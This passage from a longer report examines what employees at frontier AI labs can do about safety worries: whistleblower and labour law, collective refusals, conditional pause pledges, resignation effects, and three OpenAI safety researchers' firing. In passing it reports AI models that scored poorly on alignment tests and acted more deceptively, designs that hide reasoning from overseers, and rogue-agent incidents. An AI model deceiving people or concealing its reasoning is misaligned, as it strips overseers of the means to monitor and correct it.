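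A promise not to criticise the company is a more serious obstacle. In 2024, Habryka challenged Anthropic about such promises in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*. The company admitted that it had routinely put them in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but said it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. It also said that criticism had never put anyone's vested shares at risk. Habryka disputed its account. Employees should therefore read what they have signed before relying on a company's general assurances, and should not sign anything new when they leave until a lawyer has seen it.

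The evidence that would most persuade outsiders, such as a test result, is often what the employee can't publish. Ellen recommends that a potential whistleblower first meet a lawyer in person. US securities rules forbid companies from stopping anyone who wants to report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so someone who believes Anthropic misled investors about a danger can take the documents there. They can then resign and give their general reasons in public, without posting the test result online.

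## What staff can do together while still employed

Employees who think their lab is moving too fast can keep their jobs and act as a group, by making joint demands, refusing certain work or threatening to strike. In September 2026, two days after Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin launched the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help them do this. The group began as an informal project, The Irish Times reported, and wants to create stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who were staying to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

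### Why researchers have bargaining power

Alexander took up the idea in November, a few weeks after arguing against mass resignations. He thinks lab employees should form unions, or looser bodies with a less confrontational name such as "research council". Union drives are hardest where an employer can easily replace everyone who joins. A lab can't easily replace its best researchers, so he expects that if a dozen of them threatened to leave, executives would negotiate whether or not the law required them to.

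Researchers' pay supports this view. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that some had received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. OpenAI staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. But the labs were also under political pressure after a summer of safety incidents, so it is hard to say how much staff contributed to the change. OpenAI also showed that its tolerance for dissent was limited when it fired three safety researchers in October.

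A staff body could demand a deadline for giving outside evaluators the access the labs promised them, or regular reports on how much computing power goes to safety research. It could also make executives' promises more believable, because someone inside the company would be ready to complain if the executives broke one. Alexander thinks this would be useful even at a lab whose staff trust its leaders.

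His most ambitious idea is for staff at two labs to refuse the same work together. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to switch to a model design that does more of its reasoning internally, where people can't read it, and say that Anthropic will build it first if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If they said yes, both groups could refuse, and neither company would have to worry about the other building it first. Google and Meta could still go ahead, so such a deal would mainly be useful as a standard that the rest of the industry or a government could adopt.

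### What American labour law protects

Alexander relies on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers most private employers. Section 7 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which broadly means employees acting together over their interests at work. They don't need a recognised union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven workers fired for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. Alexander is therefore right that two employees can be enough, provided they act for a purpose the Act covers.

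However, the Act doesn't protect supervisors, so a company can generally fire them for joining a staff campaign. Section 2 defines a supervisor as someone who uses independent judgement in tasks such as hiring, disciplining, directing or assigning work to other employees, whatever their job title. A research lead who decides who works on which experiment may count. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help to set company policy. The people a lab would find hardest to replace, who have more bargaining power than junior engineers, are therefore among the most likely to lack legal protection.

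Staff also have to form any staff body themselves. Section 8 forbids employers from dominating or funding an organisation that deals with them over working conditions, so a research council that OpenAI's executives set up and paid for could be illegal.

The next test is whether a demand concerns working conditions. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees can pursue their interests through political appeals as well as through their employer, but that the connection to their jobs can become too weak for the Act to protect them. Demands about whistleblower protection and the size of the safety team are clearly connected to employees' jobs. Alexander suggests starting with recursive self-improvement, because it would automate researchers' own jobs and so might worry colleagues who don't fear extinction. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal,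 2026) describes another good example, a petition that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed against the company's collection of their computer activity to train AI.

Staff can have a right to protest against automation without having a right to negotiate over it. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court required a company to bargain with its union before replacing maintenance staff with contractors. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote in an influential concurrence that the ruling didn't cover decisions such as investing in "labor-saving machinery". A lab with a recognised union might have to bargain over severance pay for its researchers but not over whether to automate their work.

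Alexander concedes that a disaster affecting everyone probably wouldn't count as a workplace issue, even though it would kill the staff too. Section 502 of the law may offer another route. It says that people who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not on strike. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court required objective evidence of such conditions. Miners can get that evidence by measuring the air in a tunnel, but researchers who fear a future model would find it very hard to show that it already makes their own office abnormally dangerous.

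### Strikes and political demands

A company can't fire ordinary employees for a lawful strike over working conditions, but the Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) that it can permanently replace them. Alexander says employers can fire strikers once others have taken their jobs, which slightly overstates the employer's power, because replaced strikers who offer to return are entitled to suitable vacancies as they open. An employer also can't permanently replace people who strike because the employer broke labour law. Top researchers are better protected by being hard to replace than by these rules, at least until AI systems can do their work during a strike.

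Researchers who strike for a treaty or a national ban are in a weaker legal position because their employer can't grant what they want. In 2008 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, advised that employers could apply ordinary attendance rules to people who left work for a political protest, even one related to their jobs. The law isn't fully settled, but anyone striking for a pause on safety grounds alone should assume the company could lawfully fire them.

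Courts would still find it hard to order such strikers back to work. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle cargo for the Soviet Union. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. Longshoremen* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the federal limits on injunctions in labour disputes applied even though the dockworkers' motive was political. That same year, it ruled in another case that the boycott was illegal because it harmed neutral companies. Lab employees would therefore be safer striking against their own lab than trying to cut off its suppliers.

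Employees also have to be careful about what they say. In *NLRB v. Local 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who, during a dispute over a new contract, handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes and didn't mention the dispute. Staff whose leaflets say only that their lab's model is dangerous could be fired on the same grounds. Staff in California have more freedom outside working hours, because sections 1101 and 1102 of the state's Labor Code forbid employers to control their political activities or threaten their jobs over them. An engineer can generally campaign for a ban at the weekend, but not during a shift.

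These rules don't apply in Britain, where staff at Google DeepMind voted to unionise in May 2026. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* calls this a first for a frontier AI company. The employees were mainly worried about military uses of Google's models. British law protects strikes only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, so a strike purely for a pause would be difficult there as well. Unions are also rare in this kind of work. In the United States, 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to one, according to Andrias's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*.

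### Agreements between workers at different labs

Alexander is generally right that deals between staff organisations face less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labour is not a commodity, and in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) the Supreme Court protected unions that act in their own interest and don't combine with "non-labor groups". But in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945) the Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined with manufacturers and contractors to keep competitors out of the city.

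The proposed deal between OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff could fall on either side of that line. If researchers came up with it themselves, partly to protect their jobs, they could argue that it was ordinary labour activity. If Altman and Amodei had quietly encouraged it, a court might see an agreement between the two companies, with their staff as go-betweens. The argument for an exemption also weakens the less the demand has to do with employment. Alexander accepts that his example may be borderline legal, but thinks the publicity would help and that a court case might outlast the period that matters. Engineers who took part would be taking a bigger risk than a commentator like him, because they might become defendants.

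### A pledge that depends on other people

Researchers who would stop work only if their rivals also stopped could say so in advance. Under one proposal from 2026, each signer promises to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if N people at every named lab make the same promise. The proposed labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A signer could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A public website would show the number of signers at each lab but hide the labs' names. The proposal was partly inspired by biologists who agreed to halt their research on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

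The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why conditions like these can matter so much. Suppose 100 workers each have a threshold, the number of colleagues who must stop work before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one worker at each. The worker with threshold 0 stops first, which is enough for the worker with threshold 1 to stop. Those two are enough for the worker with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

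If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the first worker still stops, but everybody else is waiting for at least two people, so only one person stops. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. An outsider who saw one protester in this second group might conclude that the other 99 didn't care, although they are almost exactly as willing as the first group.

A conditional pledge can solve this problem. Suppose the second group signs a pledge that takes effect only when 50 people have signed. The 50 workers with the lowest thresholds each need at most 49 others, so they can all sign without risking protesting alone. When they stop, the person with threshold 50 joins them, then the person with threshold 51, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

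In the same model, one false promise can keep others from joining. If the person with threshold 50 secretly keeps working, only 50 people stop, because the next person needs 51. Some signers might lose their nerve, and others might sign to get a rival's researchers to stop while they keep working themselves. Organisers could start with a stoppage of a few days to see who keeps their word before asking for one that lasts months.

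Organisers also need to check that signers work where they say they do, without exposing them to their employers. An email from a work address would prove employment, but the company might see it. A law firm could instead check contracts and keep the names secret until enough people had signed. Even then, many would hesitate to sign. For example, someone in the United States on an H-1B work visa who loses their job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country.

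Requiring every lab to take part makes the pledge much less likely to start. If each of the seven had an independent 80% chance of reaching N signers, the chance that all of them did would be 0.8^7, or about 21%. If Alibaba and DeepSeek each had a 5% chance instead, the combined chance would fall below one in a thousand. Researchers at those two labs may face government scrutiny as well as dismissal, and have fewer examples of this kind of protest to follow. The chances wouldn't really be independent, because success at one lab would encourage others, but the Chinese labs would still be the biggest obstacle.

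Leaving them out would raise the chance to about 33%, but could let them take the lead if the stop lasted too long. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the labs they trusted least, including xAI and DeepSeek, were two to five months behind. On that estimate, American researchers could probably stop for two months without losing their lead, but not for a year.

N also has to be large enough to matter. A hundred signers would be less than 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 staff, and the company might hardly notice if most of them had jobs unrelated to frontier development. Even the right hundred might not stop a lab whose progress depended more on computing power than on people. The pledge could signal concern before it took effect, because promising to stop work is a bigger commitment than signing an open letter. But if the total stalled at a dozen, people might take it as proof that researchers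 weren't worried.

### Refusing capability work

An employee acting alone can also refuse to work on more capable models and see what the company does. Supporters think this would put more pressure on a lab than resigning. A headline about a researcher fired for refusing to speed up AI would embarrass the company, and colleagues might trust its leaders less. One researcher who joined OpenAI determined to avoid capability work managed to do so, but had an unusually relaxed manager and an established reputation.

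Critics expect a lab to sideline an employee who stays but declines some tasks, wait for a mistake and then fire them for it. Outsiders also find a resignation easier to understand than this kind of partial refusal. It can be unclear which tasks to refuse, because safety and capability work overlap. An objection to one project is easier for managers and colleagues to take seriously than a general refusal to help the company.

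Labour law gives these refusals little protection. It protects concerted activity, which doesn't include one person acting only for themselves. A group whose members keep drawing their salaries while doing only the tasks they approve of is also unprotected, because the labour board and the courts treat that as a partial strike. A signer of the conditional pledge who came to work but did only safety research could therefore be easier to fire than one who walked out over working conditions. Asking for a transfer first would usually be better. Anthropic's decision to move capability engineers to safety work shows that a lab will sometimes agree.

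Secretly slowing a project down is much worse than openly refusing to work on it. The employee could face a lawsuit, and a lab that discovered the sabotage would have reason to distrust every colleague who raised concerns openly.

### Reporting a danger lawfully

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Before that, Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's promise of silence, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. The signers wanted companies to stop banning criticism over safety risks, support open criticism, provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not retaliate against people who went public after other methods failed. Seven of the signers gave their names, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees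 sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help the signers much. Those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks the signers feared weren't illegal yet (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

California's SB 53 has partly filled this gap since January 2026. A protected employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company hasn't broken any law. The danger must involve a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The employee can tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone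 who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator probably qualifies, but an engineer who makes training faster may not. The engineer could still use section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older state law that protects employees who report suspected illegal conduct to the authorities. For example, if the engineer saw the company break its published safety framework, they could report a suspected violation of SB 53. Neither law gives staff a general right to send confidential test results to a journalist.

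Retaliation is hard to prove because companies can usually give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 makes such cases easier for the employees it covers. Once they show that their report contributed to the company's decision, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

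Congress has been considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act since May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in September 2026, but it was still pending in November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so unless this one passes before early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the new Congress, Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Grassley, a Republican, will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee. The bill could still pass, though, because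 it has supporters in both parties.

Anonymity doesn't always protect people who report to Congress. In July, Grassley asked Meta about a claim that it had fired two anonymous whistleblowers after they helped his committee investigate child safety. EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) reproduces his letter. Employers may be able to identify a source from records of who opened a document or from the person's earlier internal complaints. But an internal complaint can help the employee show later that the company knew about their concerns when it fired them. Someone considering a report should therefore use a device the company doesn't control to get independent legal advice before complaining to anyone. The nonprofit Psst provides this advice to technology workers.

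### Google and Project Maven, 2018

In 2018, Google employees won the best-known staff campaign against an AI project. They opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Staff circulated an open letter, asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests. About 4,000 signed the letter, and around a dozen people resigned. Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. Smith interviews JS Tan, who has co-written a book on tech workers' campaigns, in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*. Tan thinks the public letter worked because it exposed the gap between the company's progressive image and its military work.

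The campaign changed Google's behaviour but didn't stop the programme. Palantir took over the work, and Maven later became the system through which the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in classified settings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* cites a finding that Maven let 20 people do military targeting work that had once required 2,000. If staff tried to slow AI by stopping a single lab, a rival could take over that lab's work too, although frontier research would be harder to take over than one government contract.

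Google has since become harder for its staff to influence. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, and in early 2025 it dropped its policy against AI applications "likely to cause harm". In 2026 nearly 1,000 of its staff joined more than 100 at OpenAI to oppose the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Over 600 Google employees later asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work, but the company signed a classified deal with the Pentagon. Tan says that tech executives at first sympathised with such campaigns, then got fed up and began to retaliate. The later letters also put less pressure on the company, because the signers hadn't promised to stop work if Google ignored them.

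### OpenAI staff in November 2023

OpenAI's employees made a much stronger threat on 20 November 2023. Three days earlier, the board had fired Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had helped remove Altman. Altman was chief executive again within days, and most of the old board left.

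The threat was unusually credible for several reasons. The board could meet the staff's demand immediately, and Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, so signers risked little. In the threshold model, the job offer lowered nearly everybody's threshold at once. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, that Altman's removal had put in doubt. Staff demanding a pause would have fewer of these advantages. No rival lab would hire them all to stop building AI, and a pause would probably reduce the value of their shares.

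The staff weren't voting on a pause, and the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, said the board hadn't removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. But the directors controlled a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors, and no one else at OpenAI had the formal power to overrule its chief executive. The employees showed that they could overrule the board, and if a future board tried to stop a profitable training run, staff could use the same threat to restart it.

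## What one person's departure changes inside a company

OpenAI's employees could overrule their board in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once. Someone deciding alone whether to resign has much less power, and advice to stay or to leave depends on how much power that person has.

A resignation can slow a lab's research, which a supporter of a pause would welcome. It can also reduce the lab's safety work, leave a staff that worries less about the danger, and remove someone who might have argued for a pause later. The slowdown is the easiest of these effects to estimate.

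### How much time one resignation buys

Suppose a lab employs 2,000 equally productive researchers. One resigns, and the lab immediately hires a replacement who is 10% less productive for a year and equally good afterwards. The loss is

(1/2,000) × 0.10 = 1/20,000 of a year's research

A year has 525,600 minutes, so the resignation delays the lab by about 26 minutes. If the replacement were only half as productive as the person who left, the delay would still be just over two hours.

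80,000 Hours considers it a fairly weak excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway, although such a small delay seems to support it. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that a job offer is itself evidence that the next candidate would do the work less well. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent. If so, the replacement may come from another lab, which then has its own vacancy, and a job stays empty somewhere in the industry.

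The table shows how the delay grows under other assumptions. All the numbers are invented to show the scale.

| What happens | Delay to the lab |
|---|---|
| An average researcher leaves, and the replacement is 10% less productive for a year | 26 minutes |
| An average researcher leaves, and the job stays empty for a year | 4.4 hours |
| A researcher worth 50 average ones leaves, and the replacement is 30% less productive for a year | 2.7 days |
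| 100 average researchers leave together, and their jobs stay empty for six months | 9 days |

Losing someone with rare skills matters far more than the average departure. Group departures can also do more damage than the sum of the individual losses, because a team that loses half its members may lose everyone who understands part of its training system. But progress also depends on chips, so a lab that loses 5% of its researchers may slow down by less than 5%.

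A resignation could delay a lab more through its effect on recruitment than through the vacancy itself. If one public resignation led eight good candidates to turn the lab down, and the lab replaced each with someone 10% less productive for a year, the delay would grow by three and a half hours, which is still tiny. Anyone who resigns mainly to slow their own lab down needs to be exceptionally hard to replace, or to take many people with them.

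### When the person leaving works on safety

A safety researcher's departure delays their own team's work much more than it delays the lab as a whole. If 40 of the 2,000 researchers study catastrophic risks, and the lab replaces one of them on the original terms, that team falls behind by about 22 hours, 50 times the lab's delay.

The lab might also decide not to replace the person who leaves. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, but the team reportedly didn't get it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who left afterward, including the co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February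 2026. In July 2026 Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI's safety leaders keep leaving, and its list of departures included Miles Brundage, who had led work on preparing for AGI.

It is hard to say whether these people could have protected their teams by staying. Leike was already losing the argument over resources when he left. Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic, so the field probably lost less than OpenAI did.

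### Who remains

In an online discussion in August 2026, one commenter extended the worry about less cautious replacements to the whole industry, arguing that when worried people leave, the change in who remains matters more than any delay. The commenter thought that if many of them had left the field earlier, that summer's incidents with rogue agents would have happened about a year later, at labs that had lost most of the people who cared. Those labs would have disclosed less and covered up more, and a pause would have been less likely.

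Another commenter thought this was the wrong comparison, because a person who leaves can spend the same effort campaigning against the company from outside. This commenter thought that which works better depends on how "far gone" the company is, and that Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting OpenAI than he could have by staying. The first commenter replied that if only some of the worried staff left, their departure might slow AI by 1% and make the field 10% less aware of the danger.

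The two commenters also disagreed about the purpose of delay. The one who favoured staying doubted that alignment research could get far before AGI systems existed. The other wanted time for society to build defences, and pointed to nuclear power as an industry that public pressure had held back. That comparison supports campaigning more than resigning, because regulators and voters did far more to restrain nuclear power than engineers who quit did.

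A rough calculation shows why the filtering argument is plausible. Suppose 10% of the 2,000 researchers, or 200 people, are seriously worried about catastrophe. Half of them resign, and 5% of their replacements are worried. The lab now has 105 worried researchers, just over 5% of the total. If the replacements are 10% less productive for a year, the lab loses less than two days of research.

The result changes if resignations persuade colleagues. In this example, the lab would be back to 200 worried researchers if the 100 who left had convinced 95 of those who stayed, or about one for each person who left. Coxon's resignation may have convinced that many, since it prompted several colleagues to speak up, although some of them were already worried. A quiet resignation probably wouldn't convince even one.

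OpenAI's recent history is some evidence against the strongest version of the filtering argument. After the 2024 departures, the company still hired researchers who openly criticised it. One of them, Mikita Balesni, posted in September 2026 that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Jasmine Wang, a colleague on OpenAI's safety staff, guessed that signers of the July staff letter made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees.

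Departures may instead concentrate worried people at particular companies. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's technical staff much more aware of the dangers than people at other labs, but still finds their understanding badly inadequate. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over differences about safety, and more have joined since. Concentrating worried people this way may suit Alexander's fallback, but it is bad for any plan that needs every lab to stop.

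### A vote in a later decision

The chance to influence a future pause can be worth more than the delay from resigning, even for a fairly junior employee. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the lab will one day seriously consider a six-month pause, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a particular employee's advice will decide the matter. The expected delay from staying is

0.3 × 0.001 × 182.5 days ≈ 79 minutes

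or three times the delay in the original example. For a senior safety researcher with a 2% chance of deciding the matter, it is about 26 hours. Both figures would halve if there were a 50% chance that the company would fire or sideline the employee before the decision came. They also assume that the employee would really speak up.

There is good evidence that insiders' test results can stop a release, which is easier than stopping the research behind it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own tests went badly. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and been more deceptive. But OpenAI had another product ready, so it gave up less than it might seem. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive'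 info* reported that the company launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol that same week.

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack is a better example of how people inside and outside a lab can combine their influence. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, publicly called for an investigation. Inside OpenAI, the safety researcher Tomek Korbak argued that METR needed more access than the company was inclined to give. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak part of the team working with METR, which hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Coxon later called METR's report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", and resigned from Anthropic days after it appeared. The report had to come from outsiders to be independent, but they needed help from inside OpenAI to get the logs.

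Companies also continue with their plans after hearing objections. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior OpenAI employee, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, saying that surveillance and autonomous weapons had "deserved more deliberation than they got". Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI defended the agreement and promised to keep discussing it with staff. Entrepreneur reported that Mrinank Sharma, when he left Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Zarkesh's letter makes a similar complaint about competition.

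### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

David Robinson had more opportunity than most to change OpenAI from the inside. In three and a half years there, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He resigned and explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

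He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then improving the safeguards. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots but was inadequate for agents that act in the world. He wanted labs to operate like airports or nuclear plants, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster because other checks will catch the mistake. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever had experience making planes or reactors safe.

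Robinson also thought that nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model behave well when people aren't watching, and that more money and better procedures would not be enough because the problem is scientific. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It also said it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators.

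The essay bears on how much a person can achieve by staying. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises Robinson as saying that he should have stayed to fight for fundamental change, but that the speed of work made this nearly impossible. He had real influence over documents, but they did not produce the culture he thought they needed. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

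Robinson's criticism was persuasive partly because he was not known as a campaigner. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called Robinson sober and thoughtful and described the core of his critique as "substantial and correct". Brundage regretted helping to popularise iterative deployment, because it had given companies an excuse to be sloppy. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed, arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment is how people will have found out. A departure can start this kind of argument among those who stay. It would matter much more if OpenAI then hired experienced safety engineers.

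### The three firings at OpenAI

On 1 October, two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers. They were Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denied punishing them for raising safety concerns and declined to say more, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

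The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, a technology news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Greenblatt. A week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

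The researchers deny leaking anything confidential, and Greenblatt denies being the site's source. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak told people he was fired over how he communicated with METR. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes his reply that "talking to METR" was his job. Wang says the company's reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. She also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings.

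KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual." Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that without seeing its evidence. A lab has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, and someone can do excellent safety work and still mishandle a secret. But the researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, says the company fired him on a pretext in 2024 after he took security concerns to its board.

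The effect on colleagues doesn't depend entirely on who is right. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, cautious employees will talk to evaluators less. In their open letter, the three wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also wanted clear rules for working with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations and later announced that it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

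The case weakens the argument for saving one's influence for a later crisis. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he could say so. Within three weeks he had lost his job. By then, the three researchers had already used their influence to help get METR into the company and to make the readability of models' reasoning a subject that its leaders had to address. If they had kept quiet to protect their positions, they might have achieved neither.

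### Why managers fear a pause

An executive who favours a pause also has to worry about losing the people who don't. Capability researchers often hold a lot of stock, and a pause would probably lower its price. Suppose 500 of them hold $10 million each and a pause cuts the share price by 30%. Each would lose $3 million on paper, and compensating them all would cost $1.5 billion.

A rival could offer a paused company's researchers new shares and let them keep working. They would also keep the status of building the most capable model, which they would lose if they spent a year on maintenance. If many of them moved, the company would resume work with a weaker team and a stronger competitor. A lab that expects this has a reason never to pause, even if its leaders think the danger is serious.

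Equity also works against a pause by keeping worried employees quiet. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because of how they are paid, an effect known as "golden handcuffs". Worried employees therefore lose money if the company stops, just as enthusiastic ones do.

Labs could reduce these problems in advance. One proposal from before the 2026 debate recommends giving capability staff early warning of a pause, other projects to work on, or even several years of paid leave. Commenters suggested paying people mainly in money that would keep its value if capability work stopped, buying back shares, and giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project they would join if the company paused. In its original scaling policy, since rewritten, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. Software companies often move people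 between teams, so reassigning a few hundred researchers is feasible, but stopping them from leaving is harder.

This gives worried capability researchers a kind of influence that safety staff mostly lack. If 100 of the 500 told managers they would stay through a pause and work on safety, pausing would become much less risky for the company. An engineer who makes this offer while still doing capability work is speeding up the race, so the offer justifies staying only if managers know about it and take it seriously.

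### How career advice has changed

In 2023, 80,000 Hours said that "many" roles at frontier labs had high potential to reduce risks from AI, and it listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance among the advantages of working at one. But it already warned that some roles could do substantial harm.

The organisation began revising its review in May 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more concerned. In the latest version, substantially updated that August and still current in September 2026, its recommendation is "it's complicated", and it now says that "some" roles have high potential. It still favours certain jobs in safety research, governance and information security, but advises people to avoid most others unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. It now treats changing the company's culture as a possible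 bonus rather than a good reason to join.

80,000 Hours also warns applicants that a lab's staff are a selected group who tend to believe in its decisions, so even their honest answers will give a biased picture. 80,000 Hours discloses that it may be biased too, because Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

80,000 Hours' more recent page for current OpenAI staff, *What should you do next?*, is more urgent. It tells them they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon", and gives examples of people who used theirs in different ways. Some employees stayed and raised concerns about OpenAI's political activities, which led the company to make commitments. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

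The 2024 review predates the Hugging Face hack and the resignations that followed, so its comparison of the companies is out of date. It still gives lab employees useful practical advice, which is to keep friends outside the company, save enough money to leave and stay ready to quit. Those precautions also help people who don't get to choose when they leave, such as Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

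## What staff letters and resignations have changed in politics

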